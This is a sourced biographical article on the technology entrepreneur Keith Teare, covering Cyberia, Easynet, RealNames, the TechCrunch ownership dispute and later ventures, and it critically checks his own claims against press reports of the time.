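# Keith Teare: a career from Cyberia and Easynet to TechCrunch, SignalRank and a newsletter on AI

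## From political organising to Cyberia and Easynet, up to 1997

Keith Teare (born 1954) is a British-born technology entrepreneur in Palo Alto, California. He co-founded the internet provider Easynet and helped start the internet café Cyberia, both in London in 1994, and then founded RealNames, which sold keywords to use in place of web addresses. He was Michael Arrington's business partner when Arrington began the technology blog TechCrunch in 2005. He now runs SignalRank, a company that uses data on past venture investments to rank private companies and invest in them. Readers of commentary on artificial intelligence (AI) will mostly know him from *That Was The Week*, a weekly newsletter with an editorial, selected articles and a recorded conversation with the writer Andrew Keen. Teare argues there that AI is beneficial and that most plans to regulate it are mistaken.

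The fullest source for the years before RealNames is Teare's interview with Andrew Warner, *Keith Teare on TechCrunch, ambition, and the early Internet*, recorded for the business podcast Mixergy in October 2015, some two decades after the events. British newspapers of the 1990s support much of his account, but match it less closely on dates, sums of money and claims to have been first.

### Politics and a first computer

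Teare grew up on a council estate in Scarborough, a seaside town in Yorkshire, and studied at the University of Kent in Canterbury. The university's page *Keith Teare* lists a BA in British Constitution and Sociology and an honorary doctorate from April 2022. He traces his politics to his college days around 1974, when the Vietnam War was ending and Northern Ireland and immigration were big issues in England. "We were talking about changing the world," he told Warner.

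According to Melanie McGrath's newspaper profile *Success?* (1998), Teare set up Workers Against Racism, a London campaign group, after university and campaigned against British involvement in Northern Ireland. Penguin published his book *Under Siege: Racism and Violence in Britain Today* in 1988 under the pseudonym Keith Tompson, which McGrath said he used to protect himself from the National Front, a far-right party. Teare told her he was prouder of having written about racism than of the company he was then running, which she thought perhaps a little disingenuous.

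McGrath called this background "Seventies liberalism", which is too mild. The *Keith Teare* entry on Powerbase, a wiki hostile to Teare and his former associates, describes him as a leading member of the Revolutionary Communist Party, a small Trotskyist group. It also says that Tompson was his party name for years before the book. The entry alone would be weak evidence, but better sources support it. *Questioning everything*, a scholarly chapter on the party's origins, explains that members generally used "cadre names" for security. A Keith Tompson co-wrote one of the group's pamphlets in October 1977, eleven years before *Under Siege*, and helped run its public forums in north London in February 1979. The chapter does not identify Tompson with Teare, but Teare told Warner that he had done technical work, as part of a political organisation, for *The Next Step*, which was this group's paper.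 The shared pseudonym and newspaper make his connection to the party hard to doubt, though they do not establish how senior he was.

*Questioning everything* puts the group's core at between twenty and thirty activists in early 1979 and at about 85 when it became a party in May 1981. Canterbury was one of the campuses where it found its first recruits. Its members thought the British left relied too much on the state, and they opposed all censorship, including the student movement's policy of denying racists and fascists a platform. They had some reason to be cautious about names, because an undercover police officer was reporting on the organisation in those years. In the Undercover Policing Inquiry's archive, *East London Workers Against Racism* also lists an undercover officer under that campaign's name.

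McGrath reported that in 1981 Teare was working for a small publishing company and ended up in charge of its computing system, though he had never encountered a computer before. He became "completely obsessed" and taught himself to program.

The earliest technical work Teare describes was a way of getting journalists' copy into print without retyping it. Writers for *The Next Step* worked on Commodore 64s, cheap home computers that went on sale in 1982. Teare and a friend linked a Commodore 64 to the typesetting machine with an RS-232 cable, the standard serial lead of the time, and devised a few codes that writers could type into their text to mark headlines, italics and bold. The typesetting machine read the codes as formatting instructions and set the rest as copy. Teare compares the scheme to a simpler form of XML, a later and far more general way of labelling the parts of a document.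 Professional typesetting already used codes like these, so anything new was in bringing them to home computers. Teare is the only source for the story, but the claim is modest and easy to believe.

By 1986 he and his brother Brian had a database and software support company. It appears to be the firm later known as cScape, which Teare's biographical note, as quoted by Powerbase, dates to 1983. McGrath's "by 1986" is consistent with that date. *Keith Teare*, a profile on the internet infrastructure website CircleID, also places the start of his business career in the early 1980s, while he was a graduate student.

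Teare told Warner that he moved from politics to technology because it became very difficult to change the world by political means in the Thatcher and Reagan years, whereas technology could more quickly alter people's experience of themselves and each other. He had said much the same to McGrath in 1998, citing "the strong feeling that social change comes from technical change", so the explanation predates TechCrunch and the newsletter. The move was less abrupt than this explanation suggests, since Teare already had a software business when *Under Siege* came out and seems to have worked in both politics and technology for much of the 1980s.

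### Two companies in Whitfield Street

Easynet began on 1 August 1994 at 39 Whitfield Street, just behind Tottenham Court Road in central London. It was an internet service provider (ISP), a company that sells internet connections. In 1994 most of these connections were made by telephone. A customer's computer dialled the provider's number through a modem, which turns data into sound and back again. A modem at the provider's end answered, and the provider passed the traffic through a permanent line to a larger network. The customer paid the provider a subscription and the telephone company for the call, so it mattered a good deal whether the provider had a number within local-call range.

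Easynet got its own permanent connection from Pipex, an older British provider. It ran its own servers and took subscriptions over the phone, and its support staff dealt with "customers with strange modems", as co-founder David Rowe recalled in The Independent's *David Rowe* (2000). The Independent reported one offer with a £25 joining fee. Customers posted cheques because, according to Teare, Visa would not let a company without a trading history accept cards. Teare also said he had two months to work out how to create an ISP.

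Rowe had spent four years running a banking-software business in Poland. When its owners sold it in 1994, he put £50,000 of his savings into Easynet. Teare told Warner that he held 20 per cent of the shares and Rowe held 80. "He paid for everything and I built everything," Teare said, adding that Rowe did the selling while he himself told the company's story. A later guest biography, VoiceAmerica's *Keith Teare*, lists Teare as chief technology officer.

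Cyberia was the shopfront of the same three-storey building. Teare remembers it opening in August, but the press put the opening in September. In *Coffee Time in Cyberspace*, dated 11 September, Michelle Stavrinou (1994) wrote that it would open the next day. It would have eight PCs and serve coffee and Danish pastries. The café offered e-mail and a little tuition for beginners, and according to The Independent's *Cafe with a mission to explain*, it also planned an electronic dating service and a property noticeboard.

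Accounts differ over who founded it. Both of those opening reports name Eva Pascoe and Gené Teare, Keith Teare's wife, as the founders, and neither includes him. Stavrinou added that the women first planned a women-only café, in protest at how few women they met online, and later dropped the rule. A much later event page, Cybersalon's *Cyberia TechnoCultures 90s*, lists Pascoe, Rowe and both Teares as co-founders. In 1996 a newspaper introduced Keith Teare as the man who founded the chain. Most likely, the women conceived the café and fronted it, while the men's company supplied the premises and the connection. Marketing Week's *Launch of UK cyber bars heralds new Internet era* confirms that Easynet provided Cyberia's internet service. It is also unclear who was chairman. McGrath named Keith Teare, but an earlier report in Times Higher Education quoted Rowe as chairman. They may have held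 the post in turn.

That report concerned a dispute with a supplier, Pipex, which had cut off the first café, claiming that Cyberia owed it almost £10,000. Rowe replied that Cyberia had paid everything, and Pipex confirmed receiving a cheque from Easynet. BT, the former state telephone monopoly, connected the next branch, in Kingston. The Independent's *NETWORK NEWS* reported that BT had also agreed to refer callers asking about the internet to Easynet, and that Grahame Davies, who had helped found the rival provider Demon Internet, was joining Easynet as managing director. Easynet planned to go from 20 dial-up points at the end of the year to 90 by April 1997. Teare said the real enemy was Microsoft rather than Demon. Microsoft was about to open its own online service.

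By May 1996 Cyberia had branches in Manchester, Edinburgh, Tokyo and the Pompidou Centre in Paris, and others were to follow in New York, Los Angeles and Bangkok, according to The Independent's *Watch This Cyberspace*. Teare said that the advertising executive Maurice Saatchi and Mick Jagger had invested within a year of the opening.

*Watch This Cyberspace* was mainly about Teare's next project, Channel Cyberia, an online service that ran to a schedule like a television channel. The screen had three frames, for the programme, its advertisements and the controls. Viewers could follow the scheduled programme, fetch an old one from the archive or join a live chat about what they were watching. The programmes, which included ITN news bulletins, were mostly text and still pictures because the connections of 1996 could not carry much more. Audio or video could reach at most about 1,000 people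 at once.

The interview is also an early, mixed example of Teare's commentary. He was about right in expecting online shopping to arrive by the end of the year, once card payments were secure. He said interactive television "does not and cannot work" because people in their living rooms want to sit back and be entertained. Although the article opens by comparing him to an evangelist, he also warned that the internet would "accentuate the difference and divisions that already exist" and complained that governments were reluctant to build infrastructure.

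### The claims to be first

Easynet was not the first ISP in Europe, although Teare told Warner it was. Rowe reports that Easynet bought its connection from Pipex, which must therefore already have been in the business, and that Easynet had about 300 competitors in its first few months. Nor was it Europe's first consumer ISP, because Demon had sold dial-up accounts to the British public since 1992. VoiceAmerica's biography calls it "one of the first", which is more defensible but still generous given the 300 rivals.

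Cyberia has a better claim to being first. Stavrinou called it Britain's first "cyberspace cafe", and its founders said only that they "believe" it was the first place in the country to offer the public internet access. Within two years, *Watch This Cyberspace* was calling it the world's first. Coffeehouses in San Francisco had coin-operated terminals from 1991, but these connected customers to a local bulletin-board network. The Institute of Contemporary Arts in London held a "cybercafé" in March 1994, but only for a weekend. Cyberia can fairly be called Britain's first permanent internet café, but it was the world's first only under a narrow definition. Teare himself said in 1996 that the cybercafé already existed online as an imaginary meeting place, and that "we took that concept and made it real".

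### The flotation and what it paid

In March 1996 Easynet first sold shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO) on the Alternative Investment Market (AIM), which the London Stock Exchange had opened for smaller companies the year before. The shares sold at 100 pence each and raised £2.6 million, and investors applied for far more than were on offer. In July the company paid £215,000 for Pavilion, a small ISP with 1,600 subscribers, or about £134 per subscriber. By September Easynet's shares had fallen to 38.5 pence, after bad press, growing losses and a general fall in technology stocks. A later piece in The Independent argued that AIM had stifled the young British internet industry, and counted Easynet and Cyberia among the companies that had survived.

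Teare blames the flotation for his departure. He told Warner that once a company is public, its board becomes "extremely conservative" and thinks only of short-term goals, especially in England. When he proposed the keyword system that became RealNames, the directors told him to concentrate on the existing business. No director's account has come to light, but the share price had fallen by more than 60 per cent in six months, so it would have been an odd time to approve a speculative venture. Teare also thought Britain was a poor place to raise money. In 1998 he told McGrath that about one in a hundred venture proposals was funded there, compared with five in a hundred in the United States, and that British investors wanted half the company while Americans took 30 per cent. He arrived in California on 1 April 1997.

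The company wanted him to sell all his shares when he left, and he did, though he says that in retrospect he could have refused. He recalled a price of 50 pence and proceeds of "probably" $7 million to $10 million. The price is plausible, given where the shares stood in September 1996, but the total is much less so. The Independent's profile of Rowe valued Easynet at £14 million when it joined AIM, which the profile wrongly dates to 1995. At 100 pence a share, that makes 14 million shares. Teare's fifth would then be 2.8 million shares, or nearer 2.3 million if his 20 per cent dates from before the company issued new shares. At 50 pence they would have fetched between £1.1 million and £1.4 million, roughly $2 million at the exchange rate of the time. To make even $7 million at that price, he would have needed about 60 per cent of the company.

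McGrath's report, written much closer to the sale, fits the smaller figure. She wrote that Teare and his partner started their new company with about $3 million of private finance, much of it from his Easynet stake.

Teare also told Warner that the shares reached £20 a year later, and that he would have made about $200 million by waiting. Rowe said in 2000 that Easynet's market value had doubled each year since 1996. At that rate, the shares would have been worth a few pounds each at most after a year, and would have reached £20 around the height of the dot-com boom. Even at £20, 2.8 million shares would have been worth £56 million, less than half of what he says he missed.

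## RealNames, 1997 to 2002: selling keywords in place of web addresses

According to McGrath's profile, as quoted by Powerbase, Teare was trying to give Easynet's subscribers web access to Minitel, the French network of home terminals, when he had the idea that Easynet's directors turned down, which was to let people type a plain word instead of a web address. He e-mailed the idea to Jean-Marie Hullot, then chief technical officer of Steve Jobs's company NeXT. Hullot replied only "Wow", which Teare took to mean that he wanted to join. Hullot stayed in Paris, and Teare set up the company in Silicon Valley as Centraal. In the summer of 1999 it took the name of its product, RealNames.

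The best date for the company's founding is 1997, though sources disagree. Grossman's *The name game* (2002) gives 1996, the company's description of itself in a joint announcement with Google (1999) gives 1997, and the biography on VoiceAmerica gives 1998. Each date fits a different event. Teare and Hullot were ready to launch by the end of 1996. Teare moved to California in April 1997, and his lawyer there, Michael Arrington, helped to form the company. Centraal unveiled the service in March 1998 (Internet News, *Centraal Reports 6,000 "Real Names" Registered*, 1998).

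### How a keyword worked

A web address, or URL, identifies a computer on the internet and then a file on that computer. In 1999 the page for the Jeep Grand Cherokee had an address of more than 70 characters, on a site called "jeepunpaved" rather than "jeep". "Human beings were never intended to read these addresses," Teare said in Internet News' *RealNames* (1999). Addresses also changed when a company rearranged its site, and anyone who used an old one got an error page.

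RealNames kept a table that matched words to web addresses. Jeep could register "Jeep Grand Cherokee" and link it to the long address of its page. When a user typed those words into the browser's address bar, the browser sent them to RealNames' servers, which looked for a match and directed the browser to Jeep's page. If Jeep moved the page, it only had to change the entry in the table. An ambiguous word such as "Delta", which could mean the airline or the maker of taps, produced a list of choices, as Microsoft's *Internet Keywords* (2000) explained. If RealNames found no match, it returned a no-match response to the browser. Ordinary web addresses worked as usual.

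*RealNames Proposes a New Internet Naming Standard* (Directions on Microsoft, 2000) explains that the domain name system (DNS) translates a site's name into the numeric address of a computer. The DNS does not choose a page on that computer. A keyword led to an ordinary web address, so the browser still needed the DNS to find Jeep's server. Teare was therefore right to tell Warner that RealNames had added a layer on top of the DNS without switching it off. Kathy Hale, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, pointed out in 1999 that RealNames could also link words directly to numeric addresses and bypass domain names.

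RealNames also sold prefixes. A company bought a first word and controlled what followed it, so "NASDAQ" plus a ticker symbol brought up a share price. Teare told Warner that the property site Realtor.com wanted every US postcode, for searches such as "Homes 94306". The feature began as "Active Namespaces", and ClickZ's *Centraal Introduces "Active Namespaces"* gives the example of "US Patent" followed by a patent number. Teare says RealNames invented the idea, and compares it to the way Google now recognises a parcel's tracking number.

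In 1999, small businesses paid $100 a year for each keyword, which covered up to 2,500 visits a month. Large customers negotiated their own terms. eBay registered more than 1,200 names for free and paid 15 cents for each visitor.

### Search engines, Google and the flotation that never happened

At first, people had to download an add-on to use keywords in a browser, so RealNames needed other companies to carry the service. AltaVista, then a leading search engine, adopted it in May 1998. By April 1999, Inktomi, InfoSeek and LookSmart had joined, according to Internet News' *NSI, Centraal Offer Free RealNames Trial* (1999). Microsoft signed a two-year agreement that June for its MSN Search site and Internet Explorer 5 (Microsoft, 1999), and Google followed in December.

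Teare's later claims about Google go well beyond what documents from the time support. He told Warner that Google was the second company to adopt the service, but at least four others came before it. He also said that Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky" button, which skips the list of results, was "100 percent RealNames". Google's announcement describes a keyword link at the top of the results, which the user had to click, and does not mention the button. Edelman (2002), in *DNS as a Search Engine*, explains that the button opened Google's first result. RealNames may have supplied some of those pages when its links were at the top, but hardly all of them.

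ClickZ's *What's In A Name?* (2002) reported that Google, AltaVista and Go.com had dropped RealNames early in 2001, but Teare recalled that Google was still using it in 2002. By August 2001, Sullivan (2001), who edited the trade site Search Engine Watch, found RealNames links on only one major search engine, MSN Search. Only Teare reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page credited RealNames with improving Google's results by about 20 per cent. In 2002 Teare told Grossman that the deals with search engines ended because "they were costing too much money, and the bubble had burst", but he later told Warner that RealNames never paid the search engines.

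Investors put more than $87 million into RealNames over three rounds. The last, in August 1999, valued the company at $300 million. That October it filed for an IPO. Tech Monitor reported that the company hoped to raise up to $80.5 million and had lost $11.0 million on sales of $1.1 million in the first half of the year. The IPO never took place, but RealNames raised another $46.5 million privately in December 2000 (King, 2000, *RealNames Lands $46.5 Million*).

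Teare told Warner that the filing valued RealNames at $1.5 billion. That figure comes only from him and is hard to reconcile with another he gave. He valued Microsoft's stake at $80 million in a Reuters report carried by The Auto Channel as *RealNames to shut down, Microsoft deal scuttled* (2002). If $80 million was the price of a fifth of the company, the whole was worth about $400 million in March 2000, five months after the filing.

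### The bargain with Microsoft

According to Dominic Gates, in *RealNames' Mission* (2000), Teare planned in November 1998 to have the two big browser makers, Microsoft and Netscape, announce on the same day that they would build keywords into their browsers. Netscape agreed, but the following week America Online (AOL), which had its own keyword system, bought Netscape, and the deal collapsed.

In March 2000 Microsoft took about 20 per cent of RealNames and agreed to integrate keywords more deeply into Internet Explorer. Grossman reported that RealNames stopped supporting other browsers. RealNames also promised Microsoft 15 per cent of its keyword revenue, with a guaranteed minimum of $40 million over two years. At that rate, it would have had to sell about $267 million worth of keywords to cover the minimum. By Grossman's account, RealNames claimed only about $12.5 million in revenue for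 its last full year before closing. The guarantee made sense only if the boom continued, but technology shares began their long fall in the month of the deal.

### Who would own the words

The objection to RealNames was that a private company would decide which website a word led to. A day after the Microsoft announcement, scotartt (2000) called it the privatisation of internet names "to the highest bidder" in *microsoft*, a post to the mailing list nettime. Domain names at least put organisations into categories, whereas a single flat list had room for only one McDonald's. RealNames told customers in its contract that all property rights in a keyword "belong exclusively to us" and that it could withdraw a keyword or give it to someone else. Teare said these terms were vital for settling disputes quickly.

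Teare told Dominic Gates that "monopolies are not bad things unless they are abused." He promised that an independent board would allocate keywords according to what users expected, and asked why "flowers" should be any different from the telephone number 1-800-Flowers, whose ownership nobody disputed. He said ordinary words such as "books" would come later, and that "we're committed to getting there eventually."

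By the time he spoke to Warner, Teare accepted that people had reason to be anxious about one company owning the keywords, but he said an open standard had removed the danger. He said it implemented Tim Berners-Lee's idea of permanent names for web pages and had been adopted by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). He was wrong about the W3C, because the standard, the Common Name Resolution Protocol, came from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a separate organisation that develops internet standards. Nicolas Popp, then at Centraal, and Michael Mealling, then at Network Solutions, a Centraal investor, wrote the first draft, *A resolution protocol for Common Name Namespaces* (Popp and Mealling, 1999).

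The protocol sets out how a program looks up a name and how a server responds. The program can add hints, such as a language or country, and the server may return several matches or none. The finished version, *Common Name Resolution Protocol (CNRP)* (Popp, Mealling and Moseley, 2002), states that common names need not be unique or keep pointing to the same thing, unlike the permanent names Teare had in mind. The protocol would have let rivals build compatible services, but it did not cover name ownership or the choice of service. It also could not give a competitor RealNames' place in Internet Explorer, and the IETF published it in August 2002, after RealNames had shut down.

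Selling the words also made the service less useful. In June 2002 Edelman, who was affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Center, tested 500 names of brands, businesses and universities. RealNames led to a relevant site for 40 per cent of them, Google's first result did so for 72 per cent, and guessing the domain name worked for 39 per cent. RealNames had no listing for Ford, although Microsoft had used "Ford" as an example when it announced the deal. Edelman presumed that Ford had not paid. He argued that a directory had to give many names away to be accurate, but could make a profit only by leaving out companies that refused to pay. The test took place in the service's last days, so it may understate how well RealNames had worked earlier. Teare had already met the same problem in 2000, when Yahoo was his most-used keyword and paid nothing. He told Dominic Gates that RealNames would eventually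 have to "switch the free ones off".

### The closure, from both sides

RealNames paid Microsoft $15 million of the guarantee but could not pay the remaining $25 million, which fell due in May 2002. It asked Microsoft to forgive the debt and offered instead a yearly minimum of $5 million, rising to $9 million by 2006, plus a share of revenue. On 7 May Microsoft told Teare that it would not renew the contract. RealNames dismissed its 83 employees, then temporarily rehired about 15 to help customers and sell its assets. The service ended in late June.

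Microsoft said the decision was not about money. It complained in E-Commerce Times' *RealNames Closes, Cites Keyword* (2002) that a general word such as "realtor" might take users to a loan company. John Krass of MSN Search told ClickZ that a list of search results would serve users better. Teare replied that Microsoft had the right to cancel any keyword but hardly ever did. He gave three different figures. He told E-Commerce Times that Microsoft had cancelled none in nine months, and told Internet News' *RealNames Shuts Down, Blaming Microsoft* (2002) that it had cancelled 14 out of 128,000, or about 0.01 per cent. He told ClickZ the rate was 0.14 per cent. Krass said the number was low because Microsoft did not have the staff to check every keyword and had expected RealNames to do it.

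Warner raised a related criticism with Teare, attributing it to Danny Sullivan; it appears in *What's In A Name?*. RealNames had at first refused to sell generic words, then sold "Mp3" to MP3.com and "jobs" to Jobs.com, restricted such sales in 1999 and later resumed them. Teare answered that Microsoft's contract banned generic words and that MP3.com had bought only a prefix. A user could type "MP3 David Bowie", but "MP3" alone did not lead to a site.

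His answer may be right about that contract, but it does not cover the company's whole history. In August 2001, before the quarrel, Sullivan wrote of RealNames' "former sale of generic terms". In April 2002 a maker of telephone recorders complained to ClickZ that a salesperson had offered to sell the phrase "telephone call recorder". But Teare had a fair point about Microsoft's own conduct. Typing "cars" into Internet Explorer led to Microsoft's CarPoint site, and a Microsoft spokesman confirmed that the company owned more than 20 generic keywords.

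Teare told Warner that the real reason was advertising. He said Microsoft expected to make $25 million a quarter by sending the same users to its own search pages. He also said it would have kept keywords if VeriSign, a domain-name company and another shareholder, had bought RealNames and guaranteed Microsoft $100 million a year. Both claims come only from Teare. In 2002 he had written that Microsoft acted "not because of money, but because of fear of losing control". The two explanations can be reconciled, because control of the address bar was worth money and Microsoft did intend to send the traffic to MSN Search. But Teare did not mention the unpaid $25 million to Warner.

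Teare's later account of RealNames also gave larger figures than earlier accounts. He told Warner that it delivered two billion visitors every 90 days and had revenues of $34 million. In 2002 he had put its use at 500 million lookups in the first quarter, and the $34 million is nearly three times the annual revenue implied by Grossman's report.

Microsoft most likely saw little reason to rescue a partner that could not pay when it could have the traffic for itself. ClickZ blamed RealNames for depending almost entirely on one distributor. Teare defended the deal even then, telling Internet News that 480 million people used Internet Explorer and that no new naming system could succeed without it.

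The loss was greater in Asia, where many users could not easily type addresses in Latin letters. Teare exaggerated, at least for Chinese, when he said RealNames was the only way to use Chinese or Japanese in a browser. In a forum discussion of the closure, *Realnames resolves to -> gone.com*, begun by heini (2002), one member wrote that a similar Chinese service had been running for a few years. Teare was closer to the truth about Japanese web addresses. According to a news report quoted in the same discussion, Japan's domain registry relied on RealNames for all its Japanese-character names.

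### A first blog, and a change of mind about Microsoft

Teare made his case publicly on his first blog. He told Warner that Dave Winer, a blogging pioneer, had urged him to start it and helped him set it up, and that his first response was "What's a blog?" He wanted to reach Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chairman and chief executive, who he believed had taken no part in the decision. He told Grossman that the conversation did happen, but he doubted it would change anything. The programmer Joel Spolsky ridiculed the blog on his site, Joel on Software (2002), calling RealNames an attempt at a "monopoly on everybody else's trademarks" and Teare's complaints "public crybabying".

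Powerbase contrasts two of Teare's statements about Microsoft. On 7 June 2000, the day a judge ordered the company broken up in the US antitrust case, he said people should not see its investments "as a sign of monopolistic hidden agendas". On 4 June 2002 he wrote that "Microsoft killed a whole market". Powerbase gives no source for either quotation, but his statements published elsewhere show the same change. In Microsoft's March 2000 announcement, Teare said the partnership brought RealNames "credibility and validation". After RealNames closed, he wrote on CircleID that Microsoft had "the power of life and death over innovation".

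Teare had wanted the deal because of Microsoft's hold on the browser market, which was well known in 2000. Now that same power worked against him. He admitted some of this to Grossman, saying there was some justice in an online comment that anyone who lies down with a grizzly bear must expect a mauling. "I thought I could be their friend," he said.

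## TechCrunch, Archimedes and SignalRank, 2005 to 2026

In 2005 Teare and Michael Arrington, who had worked together at RealNames, finished consulting at VeriSign and formed Archimedes Ventures LLC in Palo Alto. Archimedes was an incubator, a firm that starts or houses several young companies and holds shares in them. Teare owned 75 per cent and Arrington 25. Teare told Warner that he saw himself as the product man and Arrington as "the deal guy". Their plan relied on RSS, a format that lets one website or program pull in new posts from another, so that people could read or watch something without visiting the site that published it.

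Arrington gave his side in Uncrunched's *The Real History Of TechCrunch* (2018), a post on his personal blog, and later added a letter from Teare beneath it. Both men mention the 75–25 split, but they disagree about what it covered. Teare said in 2015 that "everything we did was ours, whether we did it ourselves or not". In the letter he added that Arrington had insisted on this, since it gave him a quarter of whatever Teare started. Arrington mentions the split only as the one they had at Edgeio, the company Teare had asked him to work on. (At one point Teare agreed when Warner put the split the other way round, but he had already called Arrington the junior partner, so this was probably a slip.)

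### Edgeio

Edgeio was a market for classified advertisements that people published on their own blogs. A blogger who wanted to sell a laptop wrote a post about it and added the tag "#classified". Edgeio looked for posts with that tag and gathered them into one marketplace. Other sites could show the listings on their own pages through an RSS feed, much as they might carry Google's advertisements.

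Edgeio launched publicly in February 2006. It raised $5 million that October from Intel Capital and Transcosmos, according to The Next Web's *R.I.P.: Edgeio and TED* (2007), and closed in December 2007, when the money had apparently run out. Teare told Warner that Edgeio had priced its shares too high in its first big funding round. New investors would not pay more, and the existing ones vetoed a sale at a lower price. Mathew Ingram, in *Deadpool claims another victim*, thought the idea was good but never found much of value on the site, probably because too few people tagged their posts. Arrington said only that it was unwise to spend heavily on infrastructure before a product was proven.

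These explanations are compatible, since a higher share price would have been hard to justify if the marketplace had few listings. Teare's claim of 20 million live listings is harder to reconcile with Ingram's experience, unless most of them came from somewhere other than bloggers. Teare also wrote in his 2018 letter that he and Arrington "sold" Edgeio in December 2007, but the post he linked to announced that the company was shutting down.

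### Who founded TechCrunch

Arrington started TechCrunch in June 2005 as a blog about new internet companies. Teare told Warner it was "absolutely Mike's thing and always was". Both men say Teare advised against it. Arrington remembers him calling it a waste of time, and Teare says he thought it was too small to take up so much of Arrington's day when Edgeio could be far bigger.

In a harsh account on Uncrunched, Arrington wrote that Teare took an interest only once the site grew, and then began turning up at his house and at TechCrunch's meetups, but never wrote anything, paid a bill or worked for the company. By his account, Teare claimed 75 per cent of TechCrunch after about six months, and the two came close to a lawsuit. Teare gave in because Arrington could have walked away and left the site worthless. To avoid litigation, Arrington agreed to pay Teare 10 per cent of whatever he eventually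 received for TechCrunch, list him as an editor and mention Archimedes on the site.

Teare wrote that he and Arrington had both understood TechCrunch to have the same ownership as Archimedes, that he was "more than willing" to change this because Arrington was doing the work, and that they shook hands on a 90–10 split. He recalled no legal threats.

Teare's 2015 interview, given before the quarrel became public, supports parts of each version. He told Warner that Arrington was "understandably" angry about the ownership, so even by his own account the change was not entirely friendly. But he said he had offered Arrington all of TechCrunch, and that Arrington had replied, "No, I want you to have some." Teare left this offer out of the letter, though it would have helped his case. Only Arrington could have confirmed it.

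Whether Teare ever owned most of TechCrunch depends on the Archimedes agreement. He told Warner it was formal, but neither he nor Arrington quoted its terms in 2018. Arrington says that Teare contributed nothing but still gave him 10 per cent, which suggests that Teare's claim had some legal weight, or at least would have been expensive to fight. The two also describe the 10 per cent differently, as a share of Arrington's proceeds or as a holding in the company. Teare said that he and Arrington were the only owners at the end and that he had to sign documents when they sold, which fits a shareholding better.

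They disagree even about which venture came first. Arrington says he was already working on Edgeio when he decided to start the blog. In his letter, Teare puts TechCrunch first and Edgeio "a little later", but he also quotes his LinkedIn profile, where he had written that they started the two simultaneously. He told Warner the same in a 2015 interview, and accepted a newspaper's account that Arrington began the blog while researching new web companies for Edgeio. Most likely the Edgeio project came first, then the blog, and then Edgeio's launch. Arrington's order suits Teare better than Teare's own, because it makes TechCrunch an offshoot of work they were doing together.

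Arrington's charge that Teare contributed "nothing of substance" goes a little too far. Teare says he helped mainly by discussing technology trends, going to every meetup, often to flip burgers, and years later setting up TechCrunch TV. He told Warner that he wrote one early post, which drew so many hostile comments that Arrington barred him from writing another. The Next Web reported in 2007 that Edgeio and TechCrunch shared offices and a secretary, so the two businesses were closer than Arrington's post implies. But none of this amounts to building the company. Arrington wrote that if anyone deserved to be called a co-founder, it was Heather Harde, who joined in 2007 and stayed with the team to the end.

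### The sale to AOL

AOL bought TechCrunch in 2010 for an undisclosed price, which press reports put at about $25 million. Teare told Warner that he was not allowed to give the figure, but that $25 million was "at a low end of the range" and the price was below $100 million. His 10% stake would therefore have been worth between about $2.5 million and $10 million before tax. He thought the site would have sold for $200 million to $300 million a year later, but said Arrington was exhausted and had received death threats.

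Jason Calacanis, who had fronted the TechCrunch 50 conference, felt that he too should have owned part of the company. Teare replied that Calacanis had a contract only for a share of the events' profits, and that he might well "claim credit for things he had nothing to do with". Arrington soon made a similar complaint about Teare.

### The token sales and "founding shareholder"

Teare's statements about the co-founder title conflict. When Warner said he could find no early mention of Teare as co-founder, Teare answered that Arrington had called him that in the first articles. Later in the interview, Teare said he and Arrington had never discussed it until after the AOL sale. Arrington says that Teare had been calling himself a founder for years, and that he himself had sometimes gone along with it because he was too busy to object.

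Arrington lost patience with Teare over cryptocurrency. In 2017 and 2018 many companies raised money through initial coin offerings (ICOs), selling digital tokens to the public. Arrington wrote on Uncrunched that Teare was advising what looked like more than a dozen of them, and that they advertised him as TechCrunch's founder or co-founder. Almost every week people asked Arrington about his connection to an offering he had never heard of. He said the companies were misleading investors, at a time when the US securities regulator was examining such sales, and that his lawyer would ask them to correct their documents. He wanted Teare to stop using the title and to give any tokens he had earned with it to charity.

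Teare answered that he did not want his ICO work to rest on "any false credit for TechCrunch", and suggested the words "founding shareholder". Arrington accepted those words but rejected parts of the letter. Teare also agreed to ask the companies he was advising to update their websites and documents. When Arrington announced the compromise, he did not mention what would happen to the tokens.

The Hustle's *Will the real TechCrunch founder please stand up?* reported that Teare said he never claimed credit for TechCrunch, which is roughly what he wrote about the work of building it. According to some later summaries, he denied ever presenting himself as a founder, which is wrong. In the letter he wrote "I was the co-founder of TechCrunch", and even after suggesting the new wording, he explained why he thought the old wording was correct.

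Most of his biographies now keep to the compromise. NFX's *Investing Profile* and The Org both list him as founding shareholder, with NFX giving the dates 2005 to 2010. Keen On America calls Archimedes "the original incubator for TechCrunch", and the newsletter biography on Reletter's *That Was The Week* includes TechCrunch among his former companies without giving him a title. The exception is Media for Growth's *The End of Gut Feel*, a podcast page looking ahead to 2026, which uses the old title, "the Co-Founder of TechCrunch", though the host may have written that line.

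### Chat addresses and a British venture fund

After TechCrunch, Teare went back to the problem of names. His messaging app, Just.me, reached public testing in 2013. By 2015 he was running chat.center with the designer Alex Komarov. Its premise was that anyone could call a phone number or write to an e-mail address, but a chat message reached only people who used the same app. Each chat.center user had a web address, such as chat.center/keith, that opened a chat window in any browser, and the messages went to the user's phone. Teare told Warner that the service was "very like RealNames", which had also linked simple names to online destinations. But chat.center used ordinary web addresses, so Teare did not need a browser maker's permission. He still signed his 2018 letter to Arrington with his chat.center address.

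His next venture, Accelerated Digital Ventures (ADV), was much larger. It was a British company that invested in technology businesses at every stage of growth. Alternative Credit Investor's *BBB-backed tech funding platform open to P2P startups* (2016) reported its launch on 30 November 2016. ADV had £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank, the insurer Legal & General and Woodford Investment Management. A third of the money came from a British Business Bank programme, according to PCGamesInsider.biz. ADV aimed to invest more than £200 million a year, which exceeded its total funding, so it must have counted on raising a good deal more. Lee Strafford was chief executive. Open to Debate lists Teare as executive chairman, and NFX also lists him as managing partner for the United States.

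ADV's investments included the online doctor service Push Doctor and the home-ownership company Unmortgage. In August 2019, City AM's *Woodford to offload stake in Push Doctor-backer ADV to Legal & General* reported that the fund manager Neil Woodford, whose firm was in difficulty, was about to sell its 40 per cent stake in ADV to Legal & General. The sale probably went through, since Dealroom's *Accelerated Digital Ventures* lists Legal & General as the majority owner. It is unclear how well ADV's investments did or when Teare left.

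### SignalRank

Teare founded SignalRank in Palo Alto in 2021. It works somewhat like an index fund for private companies, investing in many of them according to a rule. It invests at Series B, typically a young company's third funding round, after the seed round and Series A.

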